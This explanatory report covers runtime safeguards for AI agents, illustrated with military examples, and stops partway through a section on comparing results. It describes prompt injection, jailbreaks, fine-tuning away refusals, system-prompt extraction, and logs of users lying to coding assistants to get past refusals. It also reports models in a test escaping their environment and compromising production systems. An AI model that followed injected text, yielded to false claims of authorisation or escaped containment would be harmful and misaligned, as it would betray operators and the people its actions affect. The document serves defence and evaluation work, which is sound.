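# Runtime control of AI systems under adversarial attack

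## Guardrails, monitors and the attacks they face

Runtime control of an AI system means controlling what the system does while people are using it. By then training is finished, so whoever runs the system has to work with the model as it is. The available measures are written instructions, the model's trained refusal of certain requests, programs that check the text going in and out, and limits on the files, accounts and machines the system can access. These measures are called safeguards because they are meant to stop the system from doing harm or being misused. The subject differs from ordinary reliability engineering because somebody is trying to make the safeguards fail. A fault that randomly affects one in ten thousand requests is a nuisance, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it on purpose.

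Most of the systems covered here are built on large language models, programs that take in text and produce a likely continuation. A plain chatbot returns only text, while an agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a hybrid of ordinary software and AI models, with a memory, a set of tools and an outside environment that the tools read from and write to. The ordinary software is important for security because it can enforce rules that the model might not follow when instructed.

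### One request, from prompt to action

Suppose the maintenance office of an air base uses an agent to manage orders for spare parts. A sergeant asks it to read the supplier's latest notice and update the delivery date on the office's order.

Before the sergeant types anything, the software gives the model a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions in plain language and comes before everything else the model receives. Here it might tell the model to deal only with parts orders, never to change quantities, and to ignore any instructions it finds in suppliers' documents. The model has also been trained to refuse some requests. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, explains in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that developers train a model further after its first round of training, using model answers and human ratings, to curb harmful output. The system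 prompt and trained refusals together make up the prompt-level guardrails, which work only if the model follows them.

The sergeant's message then passes through an input classifier, a separate model or program that labels text as allowed or not. If the message is allowed, the model's first output is a proposal to fetch the supplier's notice. The software fetches the notice and adds its text to the model's input. A careful operator runs a classifier on this text too, because the notice comes from outside the base. *Input threats*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), recommends checking such material as early as possible, for instance when it is retrieved.

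Next, the model proposes a second tool call, to write a new date into the order database. The database hasn't changed yet, because a language model only emits text, and ordinary software has to read that text and carry out the update. Action-level enforcement consists of checks outside the model, between proposal and execution, that decide whether the requested action goes ahead. In this case, they decide whether this agent, working for this sergeant, may write to this field of this order. Permissions are the standing rules behind that decision, along with the credentials the operator has issued to the agent. For more consequential actions, such as cancelling an order, the software can hold the call until a person approves it.

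The database's confirmation goes back into the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. An output classifier checks the final answer before the sergeant reads it. The system logs the whole sequence. For each tool call, OWASP recommends that the operator record the tool, its arguments, the identity behind the call, whether a human approved it and what the policy check decided, all in storage that the agent cannot alter. Many models also write out their reasoning. The guide suggests keeping that too, but warns that it is also model output and not a guaranteed record of the underlying computation. An investigator should therefore trust the logged calls more than the model's explanation of them.

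Few deployments have all of these layers, and the need for them grows with what the agent can do. Kim and colleagues point out that a simple chatbot has a single path of attack, from the user's input to the model's output. Tools, outside documents and memory that lasts between sessions each add more paths. For example, a false statement saved to memory on Monday can influence an order on Friday.

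### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The attacker is the user, here the sergeant or anyone with the sergeant's login. The victims are the operator, whose rules the user has broken, and anyone the user harms with the result. Jailbreaks that work across a range of prohibited requests are called universal.

In prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. In the example, the attacker could be the supplier or someone who has broken into the supplier's email, and the sergeant has done nothing wrong. NIST also distinguishes prompt injection by its third-party attacker, and notes that in many cases the attack harms the primary user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post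 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an everyday example. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line of text in their CV directing the model to approve it. The recruiter sees a high score and has no reason to doubt it.

How much damage an injection can do depends on the application around the model. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a series of posts by the software developer who popularised the term, gives the example of a translation app that an attacker tricks into talking like a pirate. If an assistant can search and send its owner's email, however, a message from a stranger may be enough to make it forward the latest sales figures to that stranger. David C suggests estimating the impact of an injection by considering the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. The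 maintenance office would then ask what a hostile supplier could do with write access to the order database, which it can answer without knowing anything about language models.

Willison judged in 2024 that jailbreaks were the lesser danger, because they usually led to an embarrassing screenshot and criminals could look things up elsewhere. That judgement applied to the models of the time, and it weakens as models come to know and do more than a determined person could manage alone. It also assumes a public chatbot. Inside a military organisation, a user who can jailbreak a model may be an insider with access to far more than a search engine offers.

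Sources use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" inconsistently. NIST and OWASP both call prompt injection "direct" when the user supplies the hostile instructions and "indirect" when a third party does. Willison reserves the term for attacks on applications that join trusted and untrusted text into one prompt. The two categories also overlap, since a user who overrides safety rules that an operator wrote into the system prompt has arguably done both. Buyers need to know which attacker a product was built to stop. Willison warns that a vendor may sell an "injection detector" trained on known jailbreaks. Such a detector may catch a user asking for a napalm recipe but miss an email asking for sales figures, since that request is objectionable only because of who wrote it.

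### One channel for instructions and data

The model cannot simply check who wrote the text it reads. Databases once had a similar problem, and comparing the two is useful mainly for showing how they differ.

SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. A careless website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. If the visitor typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it. This attack is called SQL injection, and it has been around for nearly thirty years. Parameterised queries prevent it. The program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the value separately, so the database treats anything the visitor typed as a value, never as a command.

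A language model has no such slot. The system prompt, the sergeant's request, the supplier's notice and the results of earlier tool calls become one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words coded as numbers. As David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", and the model computes a likely one from the whole sequence.

Mixing instructions with data causes trouble even when nobody is attacking. Willison reports that someone built a question-answering demo on the documentation for one of his programs and asked it about the meaning of life. The search step retrieved release notes containing a sample prompt that asked for a gerbil impression, and the model followed that prompt and answered as a witty gerbil. He also relays OpenAI's admission that an early audio model, when asked to read aloud the question "What is the capital of Italy", would often say "Rome".

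Developers wrap each stretch of text in role tags, which label it as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself, and train the model to give some roles more authority than others. If models relied on these tags, a command inside a web page would carry no authority, however it was worded. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether they do. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same, the classifier could learn only the tags' effect on that activity. When they applied it to text whose style and tag disagreed, it sorted the text by style, showing that the model's internal activity is much the same for text that sounds like a user's and text tagged as a user's.

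The same measurement also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, and the method needs access to a model's internals, which outsiders lack for most commercial systems. Still, the result fits what one would expect from the architecture, and it suggests why a model can score well on known injections and then fail against a new one. A model can resist an attack because it detects where the text came from or because the text resembles attacks it was trained on, but only the first kind of resistance carries over to new wording.

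NIST calls prompt injection similar to SQL injection. This is fair as a description of the cause, because in both cases the attacker supplies data and the system treats it as an instruction. David C objects to what security staff then infer. People who have spent a career fixing SQL injection expect a proper fix to exist and look for the product that contains it. He argues that filters, extra training and markers around untrusted text all try to impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that does not have one.

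He prefers the older idea of a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges manipulates into using its privileges on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix a classical confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable", so its operator has to reduce the likelihood and harm of a successful attack and accept that some risk will remain. If the system cannot tolerate that risk, he adds, it may be a poor use for a language model.

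David C says prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. His argument rests on how current models work, so it does not rule out a future design that tracks the source of each word separately. But an operator deploying a system this year has to plan around the models that exist. He also worries about the precedent of SQL injection. By his account, it peaked around 2010, after a great many websites had come to depend on databases without guarding against it, and better defaults spread only after a decade of breaches.

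### Asking, watching and preventing

The maintenance office has three kinds of safeguards. Some are instructions to the model, some monitor whether it follows them, and some block prohibited actions whether or not the model complies. Vendors tend to call all three "guardrails", which obscures that they fail for different reasons.

System prompts and trained refusals rely on the model to comply. So does marking the supplier's notice as untrusted and telling the model to disregard any commands in it. These measures take little effort and handle most honest users and many accidents. David C grants that marking makes injection harder, and OWASP rates it a partial mitigation. But these measures work through text, as the attacker does, and nothing in the system prevents a well-chosen sentence in the notice from influencing the model as strongly as the operator's instructions.

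Classifiers, logs and runtime monitors all work by detection. A runtime monitor is a component that observes a system in use and can raise an alarm or block an action. A classifier can block only the attacks it recognises, and it will also stop some legitimate work. NIST adds that detectors built on language models are open to attack themselves and may fail on the same inputs as the model they guard, in which case the two layers give less protection than two independent ones would. Detection may also come late. In OWASP's example, an email summariser tries to send a thousand emails, and a monitor can notice this, but perhaps not at the first message. However, attackers seldom succeed at the first try. They usually have to refine an attack against the live system, as David C notes, and a run of failed tool calls may reveal them while there is still time to act.

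Permissions and action-level enforcement block forbidden actions using ordinary code that compares each request with a rule, so no wording in the supplier's notice can change the result. If the agent's credentials do not allow it to change quantities, it cannot change them even when the supplier controls it completely. These controls fail mostly because people grant too much access. An agent that inherits all of the sergeant's rights has far more than the job needs, and OWASP concedes that operators grant too much because they often cannot tell in advance exactly what a task will require. Permissions also cannot distinguish good uses of an allowed action from bad ones. This agent has to be able to write delivery dates, so a hostile notice can still get it to write a false one.

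Human approval is harder to classify as prevention or monitoring. It blocks an action until a person agrees, but it relies on that person to spot the bad request among the good ones. OWASP considers it strong when an operator reserves it for a few critical actions. Otherwise, OWASP expects it to weaken quickly, because people who approve harmless requests all day stop reading them.

Official and industry advice now leans towards prevention. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP again ranks prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of the ten main risks in language-model applications, and that OWASP tells designers to assume the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail. Injection would not have made the list on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop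 injection, so that few clean cases reach the public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had so far found easier ways in. The ranking is evidence of what practitioners fear. A stronger reason to design for a breach is that instructions and data share a channel, whether or not anyone has exploited it yet.

Prevention is less useful against a jailbreak when the harmful product is the answer itself, such as an explanation of something dangerous, because there is no tool call to refuse. The operator must then rely on instructing the model to refuse and monitoring its behavior. The operator can still control who may use the system and what data it holds. NIST advises designing on the assumption that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it. In the maintenance office, if the sergeant does not need to know where the aircraft are going, the flight plans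 should not be stored anywhere the agent can read them.

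## Stating what the attacker can do

The maintenance office must decide whom its safeguards have to stop before it can judge them, because a permission that stops a dishonest supplier may not stop a dishonest sergeant. A threat model records that decision by stating who the attacker is, what access, knowledge and budget they have, and what they want to achieve.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence. They wrote mainly about image classifiers, which an attacker fools by altering pixels, but their reasoning applies to any safeguard. The claim "Our filter stops attacks" is trivially false if the attacker may rewrite the filter, and impossible to refute if the vendor can declare after each failure that the attack did not count. A test could disprove the claim that the filter stops a user who has 1,000 attempts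 and cannot see its scores. Testers also have to keep to the stated conditions. If they break a product by means its maker had excluded, they may show that it has little practical use, but they have not refuted the claim.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises taking this step before listing any safeguards. A developer starts from a line of policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyber attacks, and turns it into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. The developer then specifies which attackers the requirement covers and what it assumes about them. For the maintenance office, "suppliers may not change quantities" might become "no text in a supplier's document can change a quantity, even if the supplier knows how the agent works". That wording is a reason to enforce the rule with a permission rather than an instruction to the model.

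### The parts of a threat model

A description of the attacker starts with their position, meaning what they can reach at the moment of attack. Kim and colleagues sort attackers by position into three groups: external attackers, who can only alter material the agent may later read; user-level attackers, who can type to the agent; and internal attackers, who can reach the model, its memory or other components. They consider the external attacker the most constrained but highly realistic, and the internal attacker the most dangerous but less practical. A state intelligence service could fall into any of these groups, since it might plant a document, recruit a user or break into the server. Writing "state actor" in a threat model therefore describes the attacker's resources and patience but not their position.

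For access, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy, give four standard categories for generative models:

- Query access means that the attacker can send the model requests and see the answers.
- Resource control means that the attacker can change documents or web pages the model will read, which is what prompt injection by a third party needs.
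- Model control means that the attacker can change the model's parameters, either because the weights are public or through a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further. An attacker with this access can train the refusals away.
- Training data control means that the attacker can plant examples in what the model learns from. The planting happens before deployment, but a planted phrase can later work as a universal jailbreak, so the operator should say whether it trusts the model's supplier.

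Query access also varies in how much it reveals. A chat window returns only text, while some programming interfaces also return the probabilities the model gave to each word. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) treat these as separate settings because the probabilities help an attacker search for a successful attack.

It is easy to misread what a published test assumes about the attacker. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) assumes an attacker who can only send text and read replies, with no view of the weights or the system prompt. But anyone can download the seven models it tests, which include versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The results describe attacks on a model running on someone else's server, and an attacker with a private copy has more options. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, covers attackers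 who have the weights but excludes fine-tuning. Excluding it is a reasonable way to isolate one question, but a buyer whose system permits fine-tuning needs further evidence.

An attacker's knowledge of a system is independent of their access to it. For example, a former contractor may know exactly how a filter works but have no login. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system. In a black-box attack they know almost nothing, and grey-box attacks fall in between.

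Whether a safeguard is adequate can depend on how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker succeeds 1% of the time with one try and about 63% of the time with 100. Limiting how often each user can query the model therefore helps protect it. OWASP also recommends capping total use, because an attacker with money can spread attempts over many accounts.

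The attacker's budget also includes computing power and skilled labour. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) proposes counting computing effort and attack complexity among the attacker's limits, so that a threat model reflects what real attacks require. Nasr and colleagues are stricter. They accept that encryption relies on the resources needed to break it, but those resources are beyond current technology. A defence that a rented cluster of processors can break in 24 hours has no comparable protection.

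Vassilev and colleagues list four goals an attacker may have: making the system unavailable, corrupting its results (an integrity violation), extracting private information, and enabling misuse by bypassing restrictions on what the system may produce. Against the parts agent, these could mean stalling all orders, falsifying a delivery date, learning which aircraft are grounded, or getting the model to explain something it should refuse to.

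The last thing to define is what counts as a success for the attacker. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* counts an answer as a success if a judging model labels it harmful or partly harmful. A stricter rule would give a lower success rate for the same answers. For agents, success can mean either fooling the model or getting the forbidden action carried out. If a hostile notice persuades the model to request a forbidden change and the database rejects it, the attacker has succeeded only in the first sense. An operator should count both the forbidden requests and the changes that go through, since the requests show how much the system relies on database permissions to stop an attack.

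An operator's threat model must also cover failures without an attacker, which Vassilev and colleagues leave out of their taxonomy. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, describes a 2026 incident disclosed by OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. During an authorised evaluation with deliberately relaxed safeguards, models escaped their test environment, chained together real software vulnerabilities and compromised production systems to reach their objective. In such a case, the operator must contain the agent itself. The agent can use every credential and network connection it holds and make as many attempts as its running time allows. Its goal may be only to complete the assigned task, in which case a classifier that checks users' requests would have no malicious request to detect. Only safeguards that limit or observe the agent's actions remain useful, and OWASP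 advises that the means of stopping an agent should not depend on its cooperation.

### Attackers who know the defence

A static attacker uses a fixed set of attacks, usually prompts that other people collected earlier. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Nasr and colleagues found that developers commonly test their defences against published prompts that once worked on older models. When the researchers attacked 12 such defences adaptively, they got past all of them.

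Static tests are still worth running because they require few resources and a product that fails them needs no further study. But Carlini and colleagues call testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence a bare minimum that doesn't show how the defence will fare later. Carlini and David Wagner had used this weak attacker in earlier work, but only to show that some defences failed even against it. Other researchers then cited that work to justify testing against nobody stronger, and Carlini and Wagner now ask them to stop.

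Kerckhoffs' principle, from an 1883 work on cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Users of a cipher may keep the key secret but should assume that the method is public. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender can reasonably count on keeping something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

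A password for the order database can pass both tests, but the system prompt passes only the first. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and data. A classifier's blind spots fail both tests, because an attacker can discover them by trial and error and the operator may have to retrain the classifier to remove them. The attacker may not even need to experiment on the real system, since some attacks developed on open-weight models also work on closed ones.

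Any claim that a safeguard is secure should assume an attacker with full knowledge of the system, because the operator usually cannot tell when the design has leaked. But an operator who plans only for that attacker might reject a simple filter that would have stopped most actual attackers. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind, and they list withholding technical details among the measures that may make attacks harder. It therefore makes sense to keep the design secret and to record what an uninformed attacker achieves, as an estimate of day-to-day trouble.

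### What recovered prompt logs show

In August 2026 Cisco Talos published an analysis of prompt logs and related files that malicious users had left exposed on machines running coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers mostly used closed models, which they reach through a company's service and cannot alter.

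Most of the time the user said that the work was permitted, and the model complied. The analysts found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. Some users claimed to own the equipment they were attacking, and others described the job as a security competition or paid bug-hunting. In one case, the model gave a well-reasoned objection to a mass-mailing scheme, pointing out that the recipients had never signed up. The operator replied that the addresses came from an old user base of the same site, and the model dropped the objection and added another excuse.

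Models sometimes refused, with mixed results. One user was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, and the model resisted strongly when it became clear that nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions were involved, but it had already delivered the basic tool. Another user, after a refusal, switched to a model without trained refusals and completed the work. In other sessions, a model insisted on written authorisation, even where the same user had elsewhere got help by simply claiming ownership.

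The attackers' skill affected the outcome more than any method of persuading the model. Novices produced things that only partly worked, and they could not fix them. The most capable group in Cisco Talos's analysis ran intrusions through more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which was given the whole objective. Talos found little or no sign that any model refused.

Every test set should include plain false claims, even though jailbreak research gives them little attention because they are uninteresting. Tests should cover whole sessions and stored memory, because some users split a task across many requests or saved a claim of authorisation where the model would read it every time. Tests should also record when the model refuses, since a refusal doesn't protect anyone if the tool is already finished.

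Checking a claim of permission outside the conversation is better than refusing everyone who makes one. The logs also include what looks like a legitimate researcher working within the written scope of a real bug-hunting programme, and the prompts of honest and dishonest users can be hard to tell apart. If the sergeant tells the parts agent that the commander has approved a larger order, ordinary software can look for the approval in the system that records approvals.

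These logs are weak evidence about a state adversary. They exist because their owners made mistakes, so they overrepresent careless people. They also don't show the limit of what these users could do, since somebody who succeeds with a plain lie has no reason to try anything harder. And the users were mostly criminals or bug-hunters who worked with commercial tools and could go elsewhere if a tool refused. An intelligence service targeting one military system has to defeat that system's safeguards, and may spend years on it.

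Other evidence points to stronger attackers. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026), a summary of work by Google's threat-intelligence group, reports AI use by suspected Russia-linked actors. It also describes a criminal who exploited a previously unknown software flaw with code that the group believes AI helped to write. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of attacker capacity for planning. The highest level covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which the report compares to the work of about 1,000 leading experts over several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND has since used the same levels for protecting the know-how behind AI models. The behaviour in the Cisco Talos logs is near the bottom of that scale, so a defence ministry that tests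 only against it leaves most of the levels untested.

### Three attackers against one assistant

Suppose an intelligence analyst has an AI assistant that summarises documents captured from an armed group. The assistant opens files from a document store and writes summaries into a case file. It runs on a closed network and cannot send messages outside it. The table gives a short threat model for each of three attackers.

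| | Hostile document | Hostile insider | Captured weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A member of the group who expects the papers to be seized | An analyst with a valid login | An opponent who has seized a machine holding the model |
| Access | Resource control | Query access | Model control, on the seized copy |
| Knowledge | The general design | The design and daily experience of using it | Everything stored on the machine |
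| Attempts and budget | Few, with no view of the results, but free rehearsal on similar public models | Many, over months, under the insider's own name | Unlimited, on the opponent's own hardware |
| Goal | Hide or falsify a fact | Read files outside the insider's duties | Recover secrets from the model, and prepare attacks on copies still in use |
| Success | The analyst acts on a false summary | The content of one restricted file reaches the insider | One secret recovered, or one rehearsed attack that works |

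Trained refusals don't protect against the hostile document, because the analyst's request is legitimate. They may also get in the way, since captured papers can be full of material that a public chatbot would decline to discuss. Logins and query limits don't help either, because the attacker never logs in. Marking the document as untrusted and running a classifier over it both reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

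Permissions give more protection. The closed network prevents the document's author from receiving anything. If the assistant handles each document in a fresh session with no lasting memory, one hostile page cannot distort the summaries of the others. But the assistant has to be able to write summaries, so a false one can still get through, and the analyst has to read the original before acting on anything important. A document can also contain deliberate falsehoods without giving the model any instructions, which Kim and colleagues treat as a separate kind of attack. Such a document contains no injection to detect, so the analyst has to rely on the ordinary methods for judging a planted source.

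Screening documents for injections does not help against the insider, and instructions to the model are weak because the insider can always claim a need to know. The strongest safeguard is for the document store to check what this particular analyst may open. The store has to check the analyst's rights, not the assistant's. If the assistant has one credential that opens everything, the insider can get at any document by asking for a summary. Logs and query limits become useful, because this attacker can be identified and needs repeated access. An insider who administers the system could switch these safeguards off, so somebody else has to control the logs and the permissions.

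An opponent who holds the weights has a copy of the model without any of its external safeguards, and can train away the refusals inside it. The damage then depends on what the operator had already put on the machine. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that recover training text from language models, so a model trained on classified files needs the same protection as the files. Documents in a separate store stay safe if the operator cancels the machine's credentials in time.

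Copies of the assistant elsewhere keep their permissions, but whoever writes the next hostile document can now test it against the real model as often as needed. OWASP warns that monitoring and limits on use lose their value against an attacker who has the same model or a similar one. The operator can replace a stolen credential in minutes but may need months to replace a model. If the assistant was built on an open-weight model, the attacker could have downloaded a similar model before the first document was captured.

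## Measuring how well a defence holds

Suppose a vendor offers the maintenance office a filter for suppliers' documents that "blocks 99% of attacks". The office knows from its threat model which attackers matter, but it can't tell from this figure whether the filter would stop them. The 99% could be a share of attempts or of the attacks on some old list. A filter that blocked every document would score 100%. A poor defence can do well on any one measure, so evaluators use several together.

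### What the measures count

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. A vendor could accurately report either rate, but the two can differ greatly. If testers make ten attempts at each of 100 forbidden requests and 20 attempts succeed, each on a different request, the success rate is 2% per attempt and 20% per request.

Researchers must also decide which replies count as successful attacks. They often checked whether the reply began with something like "Sure, I can help with that". The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, explains that this no longer works because OpenAI now trains its models to reply helpfully while leaving out the dangerous part. Someone who asks how to build explosives may get a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety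 lecture. FAR.AI counts an attack as successful only if the model really complied, addressed what the attacker wanted and covered the points on a checklist written for that request.

Expert time to a universal jailbreak is how long skilled testers need to find one. Operators can relate it to real attackers more easily than they can a percentage, because they can ask whether anyone would spend that long. Computer Weekly reports that this time rose from minutes to several hours over multiple model generations for testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). But it measures only the effort of finding a jailbreak, which attackers can skip by copying a published one. It also varies with the testers' skill and how much of the search they can automate.

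Cost to the attacker measures the same effort in money. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a technical report from FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate this cost by automatically combining publicly known techniques and testing the combinations on a model. They call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyber attacks. The cost is the average spending needed to find a universal jailbreak. When the search finds none, they calculate a statistical lower bound instead.

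A jailbreak that works on 70% of requests does not count under this rule, although it would still be useful to many attackers. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds that the dollar figures assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools, and that they reflect how hard an attack is to find, not its market price. A lower bound of $10,000 would therefore apply only to this kind of search, and someone with a better method might spend much less.

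The two remaining measures concern honest users. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests or actions that a safeguard blocks or flags, and it depends heavily on which requests the testers try. The rate is lower for ordinary office messages than for harmless questions about dangerous subjects, which an intelligence analyst asks routinely.

Counting the legitimate tasks that users still complete reveals damage that the false positive rate misses, such as vague answers or an agent that gives up halfway. It also shows how small error rates add up. If a monitor checks each of an agent's 50 steps and wrongly stops 1% of them at random, it interrupts about 40% of tasks. An average completion rate can still hide a serious gap. For example, an air base couldn't rely on an agent that completes 98% of orders but always refuses the explosive cartridges for ejection seats.

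### Repeated attempts and stacked layers

The 40% comes from the same formula that describes a persistent attacker. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 100, this gives the 63% mentioned earlier, and after 500 attempts the chance is over 99%. A defence ten times better, with p = 0.1%, lowers the chance after 100 attempts to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. Cutting the success rate per attempt tenfold therefore lowers the chance about as much as cutting the number of attempts tenfold, and a query limit may be easier to achieve.

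A defence that stops most attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, AISI made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and recorded more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about 3.4% of attempts. Every model was vulnerable. If each attempt had the same 3.4% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

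Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose 1% of attacks get past a filter because it never recognises one kind of document and always recognises the rest. An attacker who sends the same recognisable document 100 times still has no chance. But an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first, so the formula understates the danger. Better evidence is a curve from an actual test, showing how many attackers had succeeded after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts.

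Vendors make a similar mistake when they assume that layers of defence fail independently. Suppose that each of two filters misses 10% of attacks. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined miss rate of 1%, but this is right only if the second filter also misses 10% of the attacks that get past the first. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first filter misses 100. If the second catches 90 of those, 10 get through. If it misses the same 100, they all get through and the combined miss rate is still 10%.

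Two classifiers trained on similar examples may well miss the same attacks, and an adaptive attacker will look for inputs that get past both. Testers can check for this overlap by running the second classifier on the attacks that got past the first. A database permission complements a classifier better than a second classifier does, because an attack's wording does not affect it. Even then, both defences fail if one administrator's stolen password is enough to switch them off.

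### From test results to a decision

None of these measures has a pass mark. In its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* of February 2025, the AI Security Institute set out a five-step procedure for deciding whether a defence is good enough. The institute wrote it for the companies that build the most capable models, but a ministry can follow the same steps.

The first step, described earlier, is to state what the safeguards must prevent and against whom. In the second, the developer lists the safeguards. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. An operator who lists only filters and refusals will notice that nobody is responsible for maintenance.

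Third, the developer collects evidence. AISI accepts red-team exercises on single safeguards or the whole set, tests on existing collections of prompts, and automated attacks by AI. It wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer gathered. Fourth, the developer plans regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that did well in earlier tests. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. AISI recommends showing that justification to outsiders and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

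The procedure leaves open how strong the evidence has to be. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) describes this as a choice of metrics and of thresholds for a given level of risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, May 2025) gives an answer for a hypothetical AI assistant, working from red-team tests to a decision on release. Safety cases are familiar in the defence sector. The UK Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56, quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

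Clymer and colleagues use the example of novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered to cause large-scale harm. Red-team members then try to get the guarded assistant to answer them, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red-team member, showing requests fulfilled against hours spent.

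Account bans would disrupt this test, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells testers when they would have lost one, and adds time to their score. A second red team finds out how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. On a military network, where each login belongs to a known person, the added time could be very long for an insider, but it would be zero for a supplier who attacks through a document and has no account to lose.

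The next part converts hours into risk. For any situation, the expected yearly damage is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of people who try each year, D is the damage from one success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The developer calculates R with the guarded assistant available and again with no assistant at all. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

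Safeguards enter through the time they cost. A novice who makes Q requests a day reaches request number r after r/Q days if nothing gets in the way. With safeguards, the same person also spends a time E(r) evading them, which gives

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can use five a day. Without safeguards this takes 20 days. If the red-team curves show that getting 100 answers takes another 30 days of evasion, the novice reaches the same chance of success only on day 50. The benefit depends on how many people would give up between day 20 and day 50, which the developer has to ask experts to estimate.

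The hypothetical developer also commits to keep testing after release and to repair the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk approach its limit. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden release of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices need time to use the answers.

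Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the estimate of how long people will persist looks especially uncertain. The model also treats time as the only obstacle. Still, a developer who uses it has to write down a limit, a response time and the assumptions behind both, which outsiders can then dispute. The argument is weakest where a few requests can do serious harm, a case Clymer and colleagues leave open. Much of the military risk is of this kind. An insider may need only one restricted file, and a hostile supplier may need only one false date, so having a month to respond would not help against either. A military operator can keep the form of a safety case but should base it on evidence about permissions and human checks.

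### Making results comparable

Developers could all follow AISI's steps and still publish figures that nobody can compare. This became a practical problem in 2026. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, recounts that when Anthropic released its Fable model to the public, officials feared people could get around its safeguards. The officials improvised and passed on their concerns informally.

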